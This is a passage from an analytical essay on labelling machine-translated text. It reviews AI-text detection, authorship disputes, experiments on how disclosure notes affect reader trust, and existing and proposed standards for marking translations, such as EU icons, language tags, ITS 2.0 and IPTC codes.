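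A watermark check doesn't have this bias, as the survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) points out. It would not flag the Polish author's own clumsy English, but it could flag the text if the author had asked a chatbot to rewrite it.

### Disputes over authorship

Documented disputes in which translation itself led to an accusation of AI authorship are hard to find, whether in publishing, at universities or at conferences. Some may have gone unreported, since universities usually keep misconduct cases confidential. Three disputes over novels in 2026 show how people treat a positive result, though translation doesn't appear to have been the issue in any of them.

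The Haitian-Canadian writer Thélyson Orélien won a French prize, the Prix du roman Fnac, on 21 September for *C'était ça ou mourir*. *The Author Who Never Used AI* (Kahl, 2026) recounts that an anonymous account on X announced the same day that Pangram had attributed almost all of the passages it had tested to a machine. Samuel Fitoussi, a columnist at *Le Figaro*, soon said he was behind the account. Orélien denied using AI, and his publishers defended him (Stargardter and Cheng, 2026, *Canadian and French publishers stand by author accused of using AI*). By mid-October he was still denying it but had admitted plagiarism "mistakes" (Rivet, 2026, *Top-selling novelist denies AI use, admits plagiarism 'mistakes'*). Plagiarism is a separate charge, so his admission doesn't show whether Pangram was right.

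*The Part About the Machines* (Tipismana Urbano, 2026) describes a report in the Spanish newspaper *El País* that the detector Pangram had rated *Donde el agua trabaja*, a prize-winning novel by the Peruvian writer David Silva Rojas, 99% AI-generated. Readers can easily mistake such a figure for 99% certainty about who wrote the book. If a novelist drafted a book in one language and had a chatbot translate it, a Pangram score would mean even less, since the detector isn't meant for AI translations.

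SmarterArticles' *Guilty Until Proven Human* (2026), a blog essay, describes the case of Jerry Falade, a Nigerian doctoral student in Dallas whose first crime novel had won a reported $2.4 million deal. His agents withdrew the manuscript in July because they could no longer substantiate what he had told them about AI use. Falade said that the story and the voice were his, and that he had time-stamped drafts, notes and dated WhatsApp messages to prove it. Such records can show that a person developed a story over months, but they are less useful for showing whether AI worded some of the sentences, which may be what a publisher wants to know.

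### Evidence that could settle a case

For the Polish post, the Polish text is the most useful evidence, because an investigator who reads both languages can check whether each claim in the English version appears in it. If the English contains an argument that the Polish lacks, the model or a later editor added it.

The author could have faked the original by having a chatbot write the English and then translate it into Polish. Wastl and colleagues' method for working out which of two texts is the original could help, but it makes too many errors to settle an accusation alone. Someone trying to deceive could also edit the Polish by hand.

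A file history that shows the Polish text growing and changing over several hours would be harder to fake than a finished text. The chatbot conversation would be better evidence of how the English was produced, because it would contain the Polish post and the request to translate it. Neither record would rule out the possibility that the author had retyped a Polish draft from another chatbot. A watermark check on the Polish could catch some such cases, but a negative result would prove little. According to Anthropic, even a long, unedited text from some older Claude models may lack the mark if someone has changed the sampling settings.

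Dates can be stronger evidence than any detector's result. Kahl writes that Orélien began his novel in 2017 and finished a first draft of more than 300 pages in 2019, three years before ChatGPT came out. A reliably dated copy of that draft would show that ChatGPT did not write any passage it shares with the published book.

Ozaman advises treating a flag as a reason for a conversation and never as proof. The Polish author could then talk about what happened yesterday and explain why they chose a particular Polish word, which would be harder for someone who had only typed a prompt. But few people save drafts of a forum post, and Kirichenko notes that proving one's own authorship is harder than disputing someone else's.

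## The view that readers should be told, and what labels do

The Polish author could avoid many arguments about authorship by adding the line "I wrote this in Polish and a chatbot translated it" to the post. Readers can't learn as much from a style detector or a watermark check. Supporters of visible notes want such a line on machine translations even where the law doesn't require one. Opponents think it will hurt honest authors more than it helps readers.

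### Reasons to tell readers

*Should Machine Translation be Labelled as AI-Generated Content?* (Simard, 2024) makes the fullest case for labelling, starting with errors. In one example, Facebook's software translated a man's "Good Morning" post as "attack them" in Hebrew, and the police arrested him. Simard also cites 2021 research in which mistranslations were more than three times as common in machine output as in professional translations, even between English and German. Current models make fewer mistakes, but readers have no reason to doubt a wrong sentence written in fluent English.

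People who can't read the original are the most exposed to translation errors. In *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied 452 people at a public museum and found that those who didn't know the source language often relied too much on faulty translations, because they had no way to check them and no alternative. Experiencing the effects of an error could make people reconsider that reliance. A note disclosing machine translation would warn readers earlier, but it wouldn't give them a way to check the text.

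Simard therefore wants notes to link to the original where possible. Some readers of the Polish post will know Polish, and others can ask a friend or run the original through a second program. A link only helps people who compare the texts closely. In *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge* (2026), 306 people judged translations that a language model had made easy to read and versions that the researchers had revised to stay closer to the source. Even when people could see the source, their overall ratings did not reliably reflect how much of it the translation had preserved.

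Simard would drop the note if a professional translator, or another competent bilingual, had checked the whole text and accepted responsibility for it. The European Commission's requirement is less clear about the reviewer's language skills. Swissinfo, a Swiss news site for international readers, keeps the note even after review. It marks articles "Translated from German by DeepL", explains that a journalist checks each translation, and gives an email address for questions.

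Translators' organisations are also concerned about respect for their work. CEATL argues that "every language deserves a human translation". When a Dutch publisher planned to translate some of its commercial fiction with AI, the writers' organisation PEN America replied in *Concern over reported artificial intelligence use to translate books* that "Translators cannot be replaced by artificial intelligence". Both statements are mainly objections to using the software at all. But where publishers use it anyway, a note at least helps prevent readers from crediting a person with the machine's work, as some of Ferstler and colleagues' readers did without one.

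Notes could also help developers keep machine translations out of training data. Simard sees this mainly as a job for watermarks, which can survive some editing. A program could search for visible notes only if authors worded them similarly and nobody removed them when copying the text.

### Reasons not to

A disclosure note can harm an author even when the translation is accurate. Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, collected 990 evaluations from 261 people. Learning that AI had helped with a text generally made people see its author as less trustworthy, caring, competent and likeable. The effect was largest for social and interpersonal writing, which would include a post about something silly that happened yesterday.

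A native English speaker can tell the same story without having to declare anything, so the burden of disclosure falls on people writing in a second language. If they avoid it by using their own English, they run a higher risk of being wrongly flagged by an AI-text detector.

Notes may also become so common that nobody reads them, as the German Chamber of Commerce warned about marking in general. Simard concedes that labels can clutter a page, and suggests one general notice for pages with many translated buttons and captions. But Simard favours labelling machine translation everywhere, partly because regularly seeing labelled translations would teach people where machine translation works and where it fails.

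The little evidence on whether readers notice labels favours the sceptics. Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026), in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, told 40 people in a laboratory to read the note above each news article before reading the article. Six later said they had not noticed or read it in at least one session.

### The same translation with a different label

To measure what a label does, researchers have to keep the text the same and change only what readers believe about it. Ferstler and colleagues compared two translations without labels, so their readers' preferences reflect quality and don't show how readers would have reacted to a label.

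*Human evaluations of machine translation in an ethically charged situation* (Asscher and Glikson, 2023) tested the effect of labels in an online experiment with 284 people. The translation was for an immigrant worker dealing with someone more powerful. People rated the same translation as less accurate, less reliable and less likely to help the worker when they were told it was by a machine than when they were told it was by a human translator. Professional translators and other participants had the same bias. The lower people rated the translation, the more they wanted to change the original message. The paper first appeared online in 2021, so attitudes may have shifted since chatbots became common.

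The largest test of a translation note found that it made virtually no difference to how trustworthy people found the news organisation. Trusting News, an American group that advises newsrooms, ran the test with the researcher Benjamin Toff and reported it in *How AI disclosures in news help — and also hurt — trust with audiences*. They showed 2,008 Americans real news stories with or without a note saying that AI had translated or summarised the text. Some people may have missed the translation note. Only 26% noticed it when they had to hover over a label to see it, while more than 80% noticed notes at the bottom or side of the page.

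The two results don't necessarily conflict, because Asscher and Glikson asked about the translation and Trusting News asked about the organisation behind it. Readers can suspect that a translation is less accurate and still trust a known publisher as much as before, especially when the note links to the publisher's AI policy, as this one did.

Labelling a text as machine translation might also make a reviewer check it less thoroughly. Li and Daems (2025), in *Does the perceived source of a translation*, describe an earlier experiment by Daems and Macken that misled professional translators about where a text came from. The translators made the most changes to a machine translation, and improved it the most, when they thought a person had written it.

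Li and Daems's results come from too few students to settle this. They asked 16 Chinese student translators to guess whether a text was translated by a human or a machine and then correct it. Each student's score was the number of errors they fixed minus the number they introduced, divided by the total number of errors. On a human translation of a news text, the four students who thought it was human work averaged 0.20, and the four who thought it was machine work averaged 0.04. On the machine translation, the only student who guessed wrong scored 0.29, and those who guessed right averaged 0.20.

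### Labels on news, health advice and policy messages

Most label experiments use text that AI wrote or edited in a single language. *Feeling Iffy About Generative AI* (Mattis, Kieslich and de Vreese, 2026) tested notes about different uses of AI in news on 683 people. Every note lowered trust, by varying amounts. In an earlier Trusting News experiment with 3,995 people, notes about using AI to transcribe interviews or analyse documents reduced trust by a small but statistically significant amount.

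Trusting News also surveyed readers who had seen such notes on real stories. Of these readers, 42% said the note made them less likely to trust the story, and 30% said it made them more likely to. These readers had chosen to click through to a survey about AI, so people with strong opinions were probably over-represented.

Prajod and colleagues looked at behaviour as well as opinions. Participants first read four articles without a note, then eight with either a one-line note or a detailed one, depending on their group. AI had edited or largely written all of the articles. Participants could spend a token to see an article's source, and after each session they said whether they would subscribe to the fictional news outlet. The figures cover the 34 people who noticed the notes.

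| | No note | One-line note | Detailed note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the article (out of 15) | 10.3 | 10.4 | 9.9 |
| Trust in the outlet (out of 15) | 9.9 | 10.3 | 9.9 |
| Articles whose source people checked | 31% | 42% | 46% |
| Would subscribe | 50% | 44% | 28% |

The extra checking is the most encouraging result for supporters of notes, since a reader who looks at the source may catch a mistake. But participants cited interest in the topic more often than trust as a reason for checking. The session without notes always came first, so some of the increase may come from participants getting used to the tokens. Four said they had spent one just to see how it worked.

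Disclosing AI use seems less likely to reduce people's willingness to read than their trust. In *Willingness to Read AI-Generated News Is Not Driven by Their Perceived Quality*, Gilardi, Di Lorenzo and colleagues (2024) asked 599 people in Switzerland to rate articles that journalists had written, AI had rewritten or AI had written entirely. All three kinds received about the same ratings. After the researchers revealed AI's role, people who had read the AI articles were more willing to continue reading than the comparison group, perhaps out of curiosity, but they were no more willing to read AI-generated news in future.

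In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, an experiment with 1,500 people, readers who learned at the start that AI had generated a public health message found it less credible and retained 17% less of the information, but their view of the institution behind it remained stable. When people found out only afterwards, their trust in the source fell substantially.

This result is awkward for the health office that translates its boil-water warning into Ukrainian. A note at the top might make residents remember less of the advice, and leaving it out could do the office more harm if someone later found out that AI had translated the warning. A note below the instructions could be a reasonable compromise, but the experiment compared only early disclosure, later discovery and no disclosure.

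AI labels don't always make a text less persuasive. *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) reports an experiment in which more than 1,500 Americans read messages about public policy. The messages moved their views by almost 10 points whether the label named an AI or a human expert, although most people believed the label.

Labels can also mislead. In *Visible sources and invisible risks*, Lin and Zhang had 433 people judge science posts and found that an AI label made true posts seem less credible and false ones more credible. A label shows where a text came from, but readers can easily treat it as a judgement of its accuracy. A note on a translation should make people check doubtful sentences without making them dismiss the good ones.

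### What the note says

Much of the loss of trust comes from readers overestimating what AI did. The Decoder's *People distrust headlines labeled as AI generated* reports two experiments at the University of Zurich with nearly 2,000 people. Participants rated headlines labelled "AI-generated" as less accurate and were less willing to share them, even when a person had written them. They assumed that AI had written the whole article. When the researchers defined the label to mean a smaller role for AI, the effect disappeared.

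Readers also find a text more credible when its label uses milder words. Florida State University's *New Research on the Effects of AI Disclosure* describes an experiment by Patrick Merle and two colleagues, in which 415 people read a short fashion story. On a seven-point scale, they rated its credibility at 5.0 when the label said "AI-influenced", 4.4 for "AI-assisted" and 3.9 for "AI-generated". The terms describe different amounts of AI work, so a publisher can't honestly pick whichever scores best.

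The evidence on whether notes should be more detailed is mixed. In the larger Trusting News experiment, people had more confidence in the organisation when the note also explained how and why it had used AI and said that a person had reviewed the text. They still had the most confidence when there was no note or when the note said that no AI was involved. Prajod and colleagues' detailed notes lowered trust, but only for lifestyle articles. Those notes listed more of the jobs AI had done, such as drafting and "factual synthesis", so readers may have been reacting to the jobs listed rather than to the length of the note.

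Even so, 22 of Prajod's 34 participants preferred the detailed version. Of the 11 who preferred one line, eight suggested a short note that readers could expand. The Trusting News result on hover labels suggests that the short note itself has to be visible.

For the Polish post, "AI-generated" would be the worst label because it suggests that a chatbot made up the story. "Translated from Polish by AI" describes exactly what the software did. No experiment appears to have compared "translated by AI" with "translated with AI and checked by a person". Readers would probably trust the second label more, but an author with weak English could add it in good faith after a check of little value.

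### From news sites to a forum post

The Polish author has no newsroom, brand or AI policy to reassure readers, so the Trusting News result for translation may be too optimistic in this case. The results for "AI-generated" articles are probably too pessimistic, because the author wrote the post themselves.

How much a note lowers trust may also depend on the other posts on the forum. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) reviews an experiment in which people read identical human-written Airbnb profiles. Attributing the profiles to AI lowered trust only when people thought they were looking at a mixture of AI and human profiles. A forum where only some posts carry a note is such a mixture. If the result carries over to translations, a note would lower trust in the author least on a site where almost everybody uses one.

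Nearly all of these experiments also measure reactions within a single session. They can't show whether people still read notes after seeing hundreds of them, or whether a note on a faulty translation leads anyone to find the fault.

In a fairly simple direct test, researchers could show readers the same post with no note, with "translated from Polish by AI", or with that line plus a statement that a person had checked the translation. Half of the readers would get an accurate translation and half one with a reversed claim. The researchers would record trust in the author, clicks on the Polish original and whether readers found the error. They would need about 400 readers per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a small difference (0.2 standard deviations) between two versions.

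### Whether authors disclose when asked

Authors who know about these results have a reason not to disclose AI use. *The transparency dilemma* examines tasks from communications and analytics to art, and concludes that disclosing AI use erodes trust in the person who discloses it. Being found out can damage trust more than disclosing, as the health-message experiment showed for institutions, but an author may never be found out. In that experiment, people did not suspect AI when nobody told them.

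Suppose that a note disclosing AI translation lowers readers' trust in an author by one unit, and being caught without one lowers it by five. An author who cares only about trust would leave out the note whenever the chance of being caught was below one in five. Readers and detectors are so bad at recognising good AI translations into English that many authors could reasonably expect their chance to be lower than that.

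Nobody appears to have measured how often people who post machine translations disclose it when a site asks. Simard accepts that general detection isn't viable and that any rule has to rely on voluntary labelling. Of Prajod's 34 participants, 24 wanted governments to regulate notes disclosing AI use in news, though five of them worried about enforcement.

A missing note is also hard to interpret when only some people comply. If 200 of a forum's 1,000 posts are machine translations and half of those carry a note, 100 of the 900 posts without one are still machine translations. That is 11%, down from 20% before the forum asked for notes.

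## How disclosure notes could be standardised

Authors who want to disclose a machine translation have to choose their own wording. The Polish author might write "I wrote this in Polish and a chatbot translated it", Swissinfo writes "Translated from German by DeepL", and another site might print only the letters "AI". Readers have to work out what each note means, and programs that collect or filter machine translations can't reliably find them.

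A standard would first have to specify which facts a note should include. Readers who doubt a sentence want to know the original language and where to find the original text. The tool and the date give them a rough idea of the translation's likely quality. They can tell from the extent of AI use whether AI translated an existing story or made one up. They also need to know whether anyone checked the translation, whether that person reads both languages, and who is responsible for mistakes.

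Several organisations have published labels or data formats that cover some of these facts. Most were working on other problems, such as deepfakes, press photographs or the workflow of translation agencies, so their labels and formats don't fit translation well.

### The EU icon

The European Commission's Code of Practice gives publishers three free icons, all based on the capital letters AI. One adds the word "generated", for content that AI made entirely, and another "modified", for content that AI partly changed. The basic icon has no extra word, and publishers can put their own text next to it. Signatories who have to label a text must use one of the icons or an equivalent with "AI" as its main visual element, and must place it where readers will see it without doing anything, for example near the headline. This rule is sensible because most people in the Trusting News experiment missed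 a label they had to hover over.

Neither "modified" nor "generated" suits a machine-translated newspaper report. AI produced every word of the English text, so "modified" understates its role, while "generated" suggests that a machine wrote the story. Using an icon without a word isn't ideal either, because in user tests across several EU countries, icons with a word such as "modified" did significantly better on noticeability and clarity. The best choice for a translation is probably the basic icon with "Translated from German" beside it.

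The Code's labelling rules apply only where the law requires publishers to tell readers, so they don't cover the Polish post. Anyone may still use the icons, but CADE's *EU publishes icons for labelling AI-generated content* notes that using them doesn't prove that a publisher has complied with the law.

The Code also encourages AI companies to add the name of the system, the company, the time and, for altered content, the type of operation to a file's metadata. Its example of an operation is removing an object from a picture. For text, "translation" would be an obvious equivalent, though a pasted forum post would not carry the metadata.

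### Language tags

Web pages have a short code for their language, such as "en" for English or "pl" for Polish, which browsers and screen readers use. *BCP 47 Extension T* (Davis, Phillips and colleagues, 2012) extended these codes to transliterated, transcribed or translated content. The extended code gives the language of the text, then the letter "t", then the source language, so Japanese text transformed from Italian is tagged "ja-t-it".

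Some specialists thought translation didn't belong in the extension. Everson (2012), in *New extension for transformed languages*, complained that the document mentioned translation four times without explaining how to tag a translation, and wanted the word removed. In the same discussion, Ewell doubted that anyone could distinguish literal from free translation, or that readers would benefit from a tag.

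A month after Everson's complaint, the Unicode Consortium, which maintains the extension, approved a separate field called "t0" for machine translation. Unicode CLDR's *New BCP47 Extension T Fields* explains that the field's value would normally name a platform or vendor. The only registered value is "und", for cases where all anyone knows is that software translated the text. Unicode's *transform_mt.xml*, a data file from version 46 of the collection, still lists no other value. Under these rules, the English version of the Polish post would have this tag:

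`en-t-pl-t0-und`

The parts of the tag mean, from left to right, "English text", "transformed", "from Polish", "by machine translation" and "with an unspecified system". The tag also avoids Ewell's problem, because it records the method of translation but not how free the result is.

Software can already read such tags. The documentation of Servo, a browser engine, covers a code library that supports the extension. But a browser that can read a tag doesn't have to show it to users, and nobody appears to have measured how many machine-translated pages have one.

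### Naming translators and revisers

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the web's main standards body, publishes the Internationalization Tag Set (ITS) 2.0, a set of labels for documents that need translating. Its provenance category can record the person, organisation and software that produced a translation, and separately those that revised it. If ChatGPT translated a paragraph and Anna Nowak corrected it, a web page could record this as `its-tool="ChatGPT"` and `its-rev-person="Anna Nowak"`. The page can link to an external record for dates or for several rounds of revision.

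W3C wrote the category mainly for people inside the translation business, such as post-editors and managers who want to judge how a particular translator or program affects quality. W3C mentions only briefly that web applications might show the information to readers. The category has no field for the original language or for a link to the original. An entry that names no reviser may mean that nobody checked the text or that nobody recorded the check.

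*ITS 2.0, ITS Tool 2.0.0* describes a tool that covered the whole tag set and was released the same week W3C published the tags. This is evidence that translation software can handle the tags, but not that public websites use them.

### Source-type codes

The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which sets technical standards for the news industry, maintains a list of codes for where media came from. The list began in 2008 with codes that distinguished digital photographs from scans, and it now covers text too. Text with automatic spelling correction counts as "algorithmically-altered media". If generative AI has rewritten a person's text to change its tone or correct its grammar, the code is "edited using generative AI". A news story written by GPT-3 is "created using generative AI".

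None of the IPTC's examples is a translation. The closest code for the Polish post is "edited using generative AI", but a program that relied on it couldn't tell the post from an English one that a chatbot had made more formal. The codes are in use for pictures, and Pinterest may label a picture when it finds one in the file, according to CEPIC's *Pinterest uses IPTC metadata to signal AI-generated images*.

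In 2024, the IPTC retired the code "original media with minor human edits" because people can't agree on what counts as minor. It replaced the code with "human-edited media", which gives the kind of change but not the amount. People would also disagree about what a phrase like "lightly edited by AI" means in a translation standard.

### Proposals for web pages

Weekly, in *AI Content Disclosure for HTML*, proposes an attribute that authors could add to any part of a web page. It has four possible values:

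- "none" means that AI was not involved.
- "ai-assisted" means that a person wrote the text and AI edited or refined it.
- "ai-generated" means that AI wrote the text, with a person prompting or reviewing it.
- "autonomous" means that AI wrote the text without human oversight.

Authors could also name the model and the company. A missing attribute would mean "unknown", so authors would have to set it to "none" to state that no AI was involved.

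Weekly classifies translation by DeepL or Google Translate as "ai-assisted", together with grammar tools, rewriting and summaries. This puts into code the view that translation is assistance. The EU, however, treats translations and summaries differently. The proposal is also inconsistent about summaries, since its boundary cases list AI summaries of human text as "ai-assisted", but its sample news page marks one as "ai-generated".

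Weekly presented the idea to W3C's *Web & AI Interest Group* (2026) in March and conceded that the line between "assisted" and "generated" was probably the fuzziest part of the idea. One participant asked about a memo that AI writes from rough bullet points. Translation is an easier case, because a complete Polish text either exists or doesn't.

Abaris (2025), in *AI Content Disclosure Header*, suggests sending similar information in the hidden header that accompanies a web page. The first version expired in November 2025, but the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, has a later one on file. A header covers everything the server sends in one response, so a forum couldn't use it to distinguish one translated post from the English replies below it.

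An add-on for the website software Drupal comes closest to treating translation as a category of its own. It has nine grades of AI involvement, and a planning document, Drupal's *[Meta] ai_disclosure*, lists one called "ai_translated". According to the documentation, Drupal's *AI Disclosure*, the add-on stores a separate decision for each language version of a page, shows readers the EU icon with a sentence, and adds machine-readable data. The add-on was still in development, and it doesn't check whether the decision is right.

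### What is missing

| Fact | EU icon | Language tag | ITS 2.0 | IPTC codes | Weekly's attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value for machine translation | No | Yes | Only by naming the tool | No | No, counts as "ai-assisted" |
| Original language | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Link to the original | No | No | No | No | No |
| Tool | No | Field exists, but no tool has a registered name | Yes | In separate fields for images | Optional |
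| Date of translation | No | No | Only in an external record | No | No |
| Extent of AI use | "Generated" or "modified" | Translation only | Separates translation from revision | By type of change | Four levels |
| Who checked it | No | No | Yes | No | Only whether anyone did |
| Whether the checker reads both languages | No | No | No | No | No |
| Who answers for it | No | No | No | No | No |
| Status | Available since June 2026 | Registered since 2012 | Published standard, some software support | In use for images | Proposal |

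The most serious omission is whether the checker reads both languages. The missing link to the original matters less, because any web page can include an ordinary link. Swissinfo's own note gives readers more of these facts than most of the formats do.

### Two notes for the Polish post

No standards body has adopted the wordings below, which only illustrate how the gaps could be filled. A minimal note could be a single line at the top of the post:

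> AI translation from Polish, not checked.

The sentence begins with the same two letters as the EU icon, so a newspaper could replace those letters with the basic icon. If the Polish text is online, the words "from Polish" can link to it.

"Checked" would need a fixed meaning, for example that a person who reads both languages has compared the whole translation with the original. Neither the Polish author, whose English is weak, nor a doctor who reads no Polish could claim to have done that. Without a definition, people would soon use "checked" for anything from a line-by-line comparison to a quick look at the headline.

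The minimal note leaves out the tool because few readers could judge a translation by the name of the chatbot. It leaves out the date because a forum already shows when the author posted. A fuller note could sit below the post, or open when a reader taps the short one:

> I wrote this post in Polish. ChatGPT translated it into English on 4 December 2026, and I asked it only to translate. I have read the English, but I'm not fluent, and nobody who reads both languages has compared the two texts. The Polish text is linked above. If something looks wrong, please reply and I'll correct it.

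Existing formats can hold most of the minimal note. On a web page, the post and its note could look like this:

```html
<div lang="en-t-pl-t0-und" its-tool="ChatGPT">
  <p>Something silly happened to me yesterday. …</p>
</div>
<p>AI translation <a href="original.html" hreflang="pl">from Polish</a>,
   not checked.</p>
```

The words "not checked" appear only in the visible sentence, because none of the formats has a place for them. The fuller note therefore needs new fields. The names here are invented:

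```json
{
  "original_written_by": "person",
  "original_language": "pl",
  "original_text": "original.html",
  "translation_language": "en",
  "translated_by": "ChatGPT",
  "translation_date": "2026-12-04",
  "other_changes_by_ai": "none",
  "checked_in_both_languages_by": "nobody",
  "responsible": "the author of the post"
}
```

Weekly's rule that a missing value means "unknown" is useful here because the author has to write "nobody" to state that no one checked the translation.

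If someone copies the post into a chat group, the code is lost and only the visible sentence can remain. Fixed wording would let a program search any pasted text for "AI translation from" followed by the name of a language. The standard would need an official version of the sentence in every language in which it appears.

### Three harder texts

If the author writes the post in their own English and asks a chatbot to correct the mistakes, the label "AI translation" would be false. Weekly's attribute would be "ai-assisted" whether the chatbot corrected the post or translated it. Given the IPTC's experience, disclosure notes should describe what the AI did, not how much it did, using a small set of verbs such as "corrected", "rewritten", "shortened" and "translated". A post that a chatbot translated from Polish and made funnier would then be labelled "translated from Polish and rewritten by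 AI".

A standard could reasonably exempt AI corrections, given the German Chamber of Commerce's warning about marking everything, though this would disappoint readers who want to know about any use of AI. People would also dispute where correcting ends and rewriting begins when a chatbot replaces half the words of a text it was only supposed to correct.

A German reader might have a program translate the English post into German. If each translation distorts one sentence in twenty, a post of thirty sentences has on average 1.5 faulty sentences in English and about 2.9 in German, so readers should know about both translations. The language tag can't record both, because Davis and colleagues don't allow the source part of a tag to contain an extension of its own. There is no tag for a German text translated from an English translation of a Polish one.

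The minimal note does something worse. The program would probably translate it along with the post, and German readers would see *KI-Übersetzung aus dem Polnischen, nicht geprüft*. This suggests that the program worked directly from the Polish. Adding the second language solves the problem:

> AI translation from Polish into English, not checked.

If a German text carries a note saying it was translated into English, someone has obviously translated it again since. The German reader could then put a new note in front of the old one.

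Both notes would also be misleading if a chatbot had written the original. "AI translation from English into German" would be true of a chatbot's essay, but most readers would assume a person wrote the English. The fuller record has a field for this, while a short note would have to begin with "AI-generated text".

Finally, suppose the author's friend Anna Nowak, who reads both languages, checks the English against the Polish and corrects it. The note becomes "AI translation from Polish into English, checked by Anna Nowak", or "checked by a friend" if she doesn't want her name on a forum. The ITS labels already cover her role. If she rewrites half of the sentences, the note is still true but gives her too little credit, and "revised by" would be fairer.

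If the author later asks the chatbot to make Anna's version livelier, nobody will have checked the text that readers see. The machine-readable record should therefore include the dates of both the check and the last AI change. Software could then warn the author whenever the check is older.

### Who could set the standard

The Code of Practice creates a voluntary task force whose jobs include finding common ways to disclose what AI did to a text and working on an interactive layer behind the icon that could show such details. Researchers, civil society groups and national authorities can take part alongside signatories, and the European Commission's AI Office will review the Code at least every two years. The task force is well placed to agree on a visible disclosure sentence, since newspapers that use unreviewed machine translations will need one. But its work follows the EU's labelling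 duty, which doesn't cover most forum posts.

The Code lets signatories and their associations agree on good practices for their own sector, as long as they publish them, so publishers don't have to wait for the task force. News publishers and translators' organisations could write such practices for translations and include a definition of "checked". Translators know best how long a proper comparison takes, though they have an interest in a strict definition.

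For the web, W3C's AI Content Disclosure Community Group discusses labels like Weekly's. Weekly proposed the group in February 2026, and the group scheduled its first public meetings for May and June. W3C hosts the group but doesn't endorse its work. According to the blog shkspr.mobi, there hasn't been much public movement. The group could help translation a good deal by giving it a separate value instead of including it under "ai-assisted".

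The Unicode Consortium already has a field for machine translation, and anyone can ask it to register new values. If someone requests a new kind of field, its committee must publish the request within two weeks and respond within four. But Unicode never withdraws a registered value or substantially changes its meaning, so the language tag is better suited to lasting facts than to the names of chatbots.

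The IPTC should probably add the machine-readable code for machine translation. News organisations already know its list, and Weekly matched the values of the proposed attribute to it, so the code could spread to other formats. The 2024 revision also showed that the IPTC can rename a code without breaking existing software, because the underlying identifier stays the same. The IPTC doesn't write notes for forum users, so forums would do better to use whatever sentence the task force or the publishers agree on.

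### Why people would follow it

Fabien Gandon, who chaired the W3C meeting in March, said he had seen great annotation formats fail for lack of incentives. He compared two older web standards: PICS, a system for labelling content, and P3P, which let sites publish their privacy policies in machine-readable form. In his view, more people adopted PICS than P3P because PICS helped with indexing.

Weekly answered that trust and legal duties would motivate some publishers, and that sites could offer labelled pages more visibility. In the proposal, Weekly also responds to the objection that bad actors won't comply by saying that the labels are for people willing to use them, much like "nofollow", the attribute that asks search engines not to give a link credit. That is a fair reply for newspapers, some of which have a legal duty anyway, but it gives the Polish author little reason to use the labels,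 since no search engine appears to reward people for labelling translations.

Machine-readable labels could also make posts less visible, because a forum or browser can use them to hide every labelled post. Only the authors who disclose would then lose readers. Forums might therefore do best to begin with a visible sentence and leave machine-readable labels to publishers and to authors who want them.

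An author who cares only about trust had a reason to leave out the note when the chance of being caught was below one in five. That threshold depends on c, the trust a note costs, b, whatever the author gains from it, and d, the trust they lose if someone catches them without one:

threshold = (c − b) / d

A site can lower the threshold without any detector. The numbers in this table are invented:

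| Situation | Cost of a note (c) | Gain from a note (b) | Cost of being caught (d) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes are voluntary and rare | 1 | 0 | 5 | 20% |
| Most translated posts have a note | 0.5 | 0 | 5 | 10% |
| The site also asks every author directly | 0.5 | 0 | 10 | 5% |
| The note also protects against false accusations | 0.5 | 0.3 | 10 | 2% |

Authors can hide a translation by skipping a voluntary note, but they have to lie if the form asks them directly. The form could ask "Did software translate this post?" and let the author choose the language and say whether anyone checked the text. If a forum again has 200 machine translations among 1,000 posts and 80% of their authors answer truthfully, about 5% of the posts without a note (40 of 840) are machine translations, down from 11% when half of the authors disclosed.

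Protection against false accusations may be the most convincing reason for authors with limited English to disclose AI translation. An author who disclosed the translation and linked the original from the start can answer a false flag, of the kind Ozaman found, much better than one who mentions the translation only after being accused.

Providers could also make disclosure easier. The Code encourages them to let users add a visible label as soon as the system produces a text. A chatbot that has just translated a post could offer a ready-made note, with the languages and date filled in and "not checked" as the default. The author would have to delete the note to hide the translation, and would need to have someone check the text before changing "not checked" to "checked". Some people would delete the note anyway, and moderators would rarely find out.

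The standard should therefore rely on claims that other people can check. Readers can open a link to the original, moderators can ask the named checker, and anyone who reads both languages can compare a suspicious sentence with its source. But nobody can easily verify that a post without a note wasn't machine-translated. A site that punished false claims in notes instead of hunting for missing notes would need fewer detectors and accuse fewer innocent people.
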